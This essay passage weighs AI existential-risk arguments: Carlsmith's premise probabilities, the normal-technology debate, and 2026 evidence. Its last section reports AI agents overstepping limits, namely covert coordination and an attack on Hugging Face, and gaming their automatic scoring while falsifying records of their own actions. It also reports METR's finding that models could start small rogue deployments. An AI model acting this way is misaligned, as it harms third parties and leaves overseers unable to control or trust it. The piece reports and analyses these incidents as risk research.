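Carlsmith set out the chain of events in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released as a draft in 2021. He gave each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The last column raises each of the first five figures by ten percentage points.

| Premise | 2021 draft | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the power those plans would give them | 65% | 75% |
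| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
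| **All six** | **5%** | **12%** |

Lowering the same five figures by ten points each gives about 2%. Two careful readers, one above Carlsmith's figures and one below, could therefore differ by no more than 20 points on any step and still reach totals that differ by a factor of more than six. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to over 10% in 2022.

The draft's reviewers disagreed far more than that. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, thought 5% was much too low and put the risk above 77%. Kokotajlo gave 65%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Carlsmith argues that capable systems with many different goals would all tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith offers too little evidence for this claim. If it is wrong, the third, fourth and fifth premises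 all become much less likely.

Both extremes require great confidence. To reach 77%, the six premises have to average about 96%, which leaves little room for anything nobody has thought of. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million requires near certainty that every part of Carlsmith's case fails. If a reader finds Thorstad's objection convincing but leaves a 1% chance that Carlsmith's argument and figures are right, that chance alone adds 0.05% to the total, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's estimate.

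The multiple-stage fallacy is a fair worry here, even though Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional. Someone estimating the fifth premise has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Those systems are probably more capable and harder to control than people expect today, which makes the fifth premise more likely. But governments and companies would also be badly frightened and would have strong reasons to shut the systems down. Carlsmith's 40% is his judgement of how those effects balance, and no data exist to check it.

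His total is also a lower limit on the danger from AI, because he deliberately leaves out other routes to harm, such as people using AI to make a weapon. He puts less emphasis than some writers on sudden leaps in ability or on one group taking over the world. Most of these other routes also depend on the first premise.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known counter-scenario is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy and society profoundly, but over decades, because it takes time to invent a method, turn it into a useful product and get people to adopt it.

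In their newsletter, they restate their core thesis, that there is "a long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society. Unlike Shermer, they value the length of the chain because it gives people many chances to intervene. They say the chain slows the benefits of AI as well as the harms.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads and which includes Scott Alexander. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within 2 to 10 years. The two sides disagree about four links.

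| Link | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI can go far beyond trained people with good tools in relatively few real-world tasks | Nothing suggests that human ability is near the limit |
| Self-improvement | Obstacles outside the technology would still limit its effects | It would produce systems able to overcome those obstacles |
| Adoption | Slow wherever mistakes are costly | Already fast, and the boldest users matter most |
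| Control | Auditing, monitoring and limited permissions can keep people in charge | These work only while AI is close to human level |

The two sides disagree even about how widely AI is used today. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a survey by the American Medical Association in which "using AI" could mean having it transcribe notes. Only about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that many of the popular figures count light or trivial use.

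But slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't break the causal chain that the AI Futures Project describes. In its scenario, the users who matter are governments, armed forces and above all the AI companies, which already use their own latest models and face little regulation. Slow adoption in hospitals is relevant to the economic forecast, but it would affect the extinction warning only if every route to the harm required ordinary institutions to adopt AI first.

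The dispute over control matters more for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can limit what an AI system can do without first making its goals match their own, much as email filters stop fraud without making criminals honest. The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable early on because they give people more time, but it compares relying on them later to relying on a good password for protection against a foreign intelligence service. That comparison is fair only if AI systems become that capable and turn hostile, so it isn't evidence that they will.

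The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no useful reference class for such an event and no precise model of one, so the estimates are only personal judgements that vary wildly. They call the risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't call speculative. Two skilled teams once differed by a factor of ten in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

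This reply seems right, though limited. A risk that may turn out to be zero still has a probability today. If research has a 90% chance of showing that the risk is zero and a 10% chance of showing that it is 30%, the risk is 3% until somebody does the research. Calling a risk "speculative" is useful mainly because it suggests that research could change the estimate a great deal.

The AI Futures Project's main historical example is weaker. In March 2020, Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the new coronavirus's rapid spread, with "base-raters", who relied on the fact that the world usually doesn't change much. The growthers were right, but this is a single chosen case, like the coffee story that sceptics tell. The group mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a possible counterexample, and says it only wants people to use the best available judgement instead of treating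 uncertainty as safety, a modest claim that Covid-19 supports.

### How much the counter-scenario should change

Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario mostly contradicts Carlsmith's third and fifth premises, that safe systems are much harder to build and that a failure would grow until humanity lost power. Carlsmith had already given each of these premises a 60% chance of being false. Someone who accepts his 5% estimate has therefore allowed for something like the normal-technology future and needn't lower the estimate just because somebody has described that future well. The scenario is a harder challenge for someone whose estimate is 65% or 77%, since those figures leave little probability for it.

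The scenario also depends on what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. They want governments to invest in resilience by spreading defences throughout society so that no single failure is disastrous. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that trying to stop the spread of powerful AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If governments neglect resilience, part of the reason for expecting a safe outcome disappears, so the estimate should include the chance that they will invest in it.

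It makes more sense to give each side's view a probability as a whole than to average the two sides link by link. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. The links in their argument therefore tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that AI is a normal technology, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 0.5%, and a 30% chance that the AI Futures Project is broadly right, in which case the risk is 30%. These invented figures give a total risk of about 9%. If the reader's confidence in the normal-technology view rises to 90%, the total falls to about 3%. In both cases, almost all of the risk comes from the view the reader thinks is less likely. Refining the 0.5% would therefore barely change the total, and evidence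 about which view is right would be more useful.

### Agents outside their limits

Some of that evidence arrived in 2026. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) had compared claims like Carlsmith's with the available evidence and found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes, so critics could fairly say at the time that this part of the argument was all theory.

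In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published the findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

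The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Some also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsified sections.

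This is good evidence that capable systems can take unauthorised and harmful steps towards a goal without anybody intending it, and that they may break a limit even when they recognise it. It therefore supports the early part of Carlsmith's argument. But the damage was far below his trillion-dollar threshold, and the agents were working towards a passing score, with nothing in the findings to suggest that they were trying to gain lasting power over people.

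The conditions were also unusual. The agents' task was to break into software, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI deactivated that model afterwards. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour. They also had to use AI agents to read most of the records. Those agents ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

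METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to the later links in the causal argument. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. Companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and remove private information from the report, so it wasn't an audit in the usual sense.

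Suppose an incident like the one in July had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 45% chance if people will keep control. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the incident should raise a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe to about 10%. Someone who had expected such incidents in either case should hardly change their estimate. Carlsmith had already given far more damaging behaviour a 65% chance, assuming his first three premises were true, so his figure may already reflect some of this evidence.

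The incident could also make the later links less likely. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last. The attack will have lowered the chance of something worse if companies and governments respond with better monitoring and stricter limits, but it will have done little if they only fix the particular flaws these agents used.

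Nobody has observed an AI agent keep running for long despite a determined effort to shut it down, or gather resources for a purpose beyond its task. In FRI's follow-up study, one of the questions that mattered most to both groups was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026. A finding that rogue deployments had become highly robust would undermine the case for control, while several years of more capable models without such a finding would support it.
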